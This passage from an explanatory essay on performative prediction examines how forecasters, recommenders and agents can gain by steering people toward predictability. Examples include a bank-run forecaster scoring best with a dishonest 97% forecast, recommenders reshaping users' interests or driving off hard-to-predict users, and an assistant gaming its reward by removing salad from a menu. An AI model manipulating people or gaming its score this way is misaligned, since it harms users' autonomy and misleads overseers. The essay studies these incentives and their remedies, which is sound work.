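The optimal forecast overstates repayment by nearly 7 points, but it makes repayment more predictable, which outweighs the loss of accuracy. For weak applicants, the forecast is 17%, and only 23% repay. However, most of the fall in variance comes from ordinary retraining, which does not reward the model for changing anyone's behavior.

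Retraining can also make outcomes less predictable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers self-defeating forecasts as well as self-fulfilling ones. A forecast of heavy traffic, for example, can send drivers onto other roads. If each point of confidence moved the loan repayment rate 0.2 points in the opposite direction, retraining would settle at 67% and 33%, where outcomes are more variable than at 70% and 30%.

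A forecast that nobody sees or acts on can't change anyone's behaviour. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is therefore too broad in saying that performative predictions occur whenever a model makes predictions about people.

### Which training methods find the incentive

A system may benefit from changing people but never learn to do it. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) distinguish learning, which fits a model to people as they are, from steering, which changes them. Training on past data involves only learning, because the data don't change with the model. But companies also choose between models by testing each one on a different group of users, and each model's score then includes its effect on that group.

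In the loan example, such an experiment would favour the exaggerated forecasts, because their average error is 0.183 instead of 0.188. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require roughly 57,000 applicants per group, which is not many for a large platform. Nobody would have to intend the exaggeration or even notice it. Hardt and colleagues also suggest that a video platform could reward its creators for consistency to make their audiences easier to predict.

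Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. They call an incentive for such a shift "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and "revealed" if the learner would learn to act on it with enough capacity and experience. In the tests described earlier, ordinary gradient descent kept the incentive hidden, while population-based training, which copies the most successful learners, often revealed it.

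They also replaced this copying with a second learning algorithm that adjusted the first one to maximise its total reward over several steps. This revealed the incentive too, so copying isn't essential. Any part of the training process that gives a learner credit for the later effects of its actions is enough to reveal the incentive.

Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, another learner gets the benefit. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to close to the level seen in ordinary training, with some exceptions in small populations.

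They then built a toy news recommender. At each step, a user arrives, and the system predicts which type of article the user will click and puts the type it ranks highest at the top of the page. Seeing an article on a topic increases interest in that topic among users of the same type, and users become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender is scored on the accuracy of its predictions, so it can raise its score by changing users' interests or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

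Both kinds of shift occurred even with ordinary training, because Krueger and colleagues had built them into the environment. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Population-based training improved accuracy faster but changed people's interests more. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. This suggests that the incentive added to the side effects that both methods share. Context swapping didn't work well here.

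### What evidence from real platforms can show

Platforms can influence what people do. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that any of its available actions could cause. They show how to get a lower bound on this power from existing studies of how an item's position on a page affects its consumption. These studies measure how much a platform could influence people, but not whether it has made anyone more predictable.

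Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Large experiments have since measured related effects. In one, published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political polarisation didn't change significantly. This is some evidence against large effects on political attitudes over a few months. The experiment didn't directly test Russell's claim, because people's clicks could become more predictable without their politics changing.

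*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. An auditor who checked only whether forecasts came true would therefore miss the influence.

A more direct test would randomly assign people to an engagement-maximising recommender or to random recommendations for several months. Everyone would then choose from the same new set of items, and researchers would measure how predictable the choices were. The items need to be the same because, as in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, people can behave more alike just because a recommender has shown them similar things. To test whether an incentive caused any difference, researchers would also need to compare a myopic recommender, which ignores how its recommendations affect later behaviour.

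### The general argument that agents gain by restricting people

The worry extends beyond banks and recommenders to any capable agent. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. An agent does better when it can predict its surroundings.
2. People are among the least predictable things in those surroundings.
3. The agent can make people more predictable by limiting what they do.
4. Its training or planning gives it credit for doing so.
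5. It gains more from the limits than they cost it.

Designers build the fourth premise into some agents. For example, the SILI method rewards a robot when its partner's strategy stays the same. The premise is more controversial for systems that only make forecasts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study a forecaster whose score normally rewards honesty but whose forecasts affect the outcome.

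In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast probability of a run is p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast is honest if it equals the probability that results from publishing it. The honest forecasts here are 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the forecaster's objective is to minimise its average surprise, or logarithmic score, which is also the standard loss for training language models to predict text.

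| Forecast of a run | True probability | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

The honest forecast of 60% scores worst because it leaves the outcome most uncertain. Announcing that a run is almost certain scores best, and a run then happens 94% of the time. The score doesn't reward harming the bank, but a run is the most predictable outcome the forecaster can cause.

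Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is generally not an honest one. In their simulations with another common scoring rule, errors above 5 to 10% were frequent. If there are only two possible outcomes and a limit on how strongly forecasts affect them, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. No rule can guarantee this with more than two outcomes.

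These results describe a forecaster that already accounts for its own influence. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that several ordinary learning methods, including repeated retraining, lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. In the bank-run example, retraining from a forecast of 55% ends at 10%, and retraining from 65% ends at 90%. The retrained forecaster never announces 97%, but it still moves away from the uncertain outcome, and it can make a run probable without any incentive to cause one.

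In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) extend the argument to language models. They describe them as unusual active inference systems that lack a tight feedback loop between acting and observing the results. They expect developers to close this loop and warn that the models could then acquire a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world. For example, a model's usual explanation of a formula could spread across the internet and enter its successor's training data. The successor would then predict the new text more easily if it produced the same explanation.

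This example shows how a model's output could make later text more predictable, but that effect alone would not give the model a drive to produce it. As with the critic, training that treats the data as fixed does not reward a model for influencing them. Developers could introduce such a reward by repeatedly selecting models whose output had made later data easier to predict. Many language models now work as agents that see the results of their actions during a task, but developers usually train them for this work by rewarding success at the task rather than accurate predictions of what people will do.

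### When restricting people would not pay

An agent with an ordinary task reward gains from predictable people only if their predictability helps with the task, and how much it gains depends on what the reward measures. Suppose an assistant orders lunch for someone who wants soup half the days and salad on the rest. The assistant earns 1 for a correct order and loses 0.05 if it asks the person first. It could also have salad removed from the menu, so the person can request only soup.

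| What the assistant does | Reward for matching the request | Reward for matching what the person wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Asks first | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Removes salad from the menu | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Restricting the menu is best only if the reward counts requests made after the restriction. Carroll and colleagues' recommender had this problem because its engagement score used preferences that the recommender had helped create. If the reward depends on what the person wanted before the restriction, asking them is the best choice, even though they remain just as unpredictable.

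Better models also reduce the benefit of restricting people. If the assistant learns that the person usually wants soup on cold days and can guess correctly 90% of the time, removing salad improves on guessing by 0.1 instead of 0.5. With a penalty of 0.2 for removing salad, removal would beat guessing at first but not after the assistant had learned more. However, learning can't make truly random choices predictable, and a more capable agent might also find ways to restrict people that carry a smaller penalty, so greater capability could either weaken or strengthen the incentive.

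An agent can also benefit more from human variety than from predictability. Suppose ten colleagues each suggest a plan, with values that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. An agent that can judge the plans accurately and picks the best one gets 1.54 on average. If the colleagues had to follow a script that cut the standard deviation to 0.1, it would get only 0.15. The benefit shrinks if the agent's estimates are noisy. Chaney and colleagues make a related point about recommenders. Their simulation counted each item separately, but a varied set of items is probably more useful to people than a set of similar ones, so uniformity may harm users more than the simulation suggests.

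Finally, people may be able to leave, which limits what a firm can gain by steering them. Hardt and colleagues prove that this gain, compared with ordinary learning, can't exceed a limit proportional to the firm's performative power. In their model, competition and other outside options reduce this power, while personalised decisions increase it. If two firms offer perfectly substitutable services, neither has any power to steer users, because they would switch. A 2023 review, also titled *Performative Prediction*, suggests studying how mergers and new competitors affect this power. People are less protected where switching is hard, as it is for employees who must use their company's scheduling software or for people who depend on a public benefits system.
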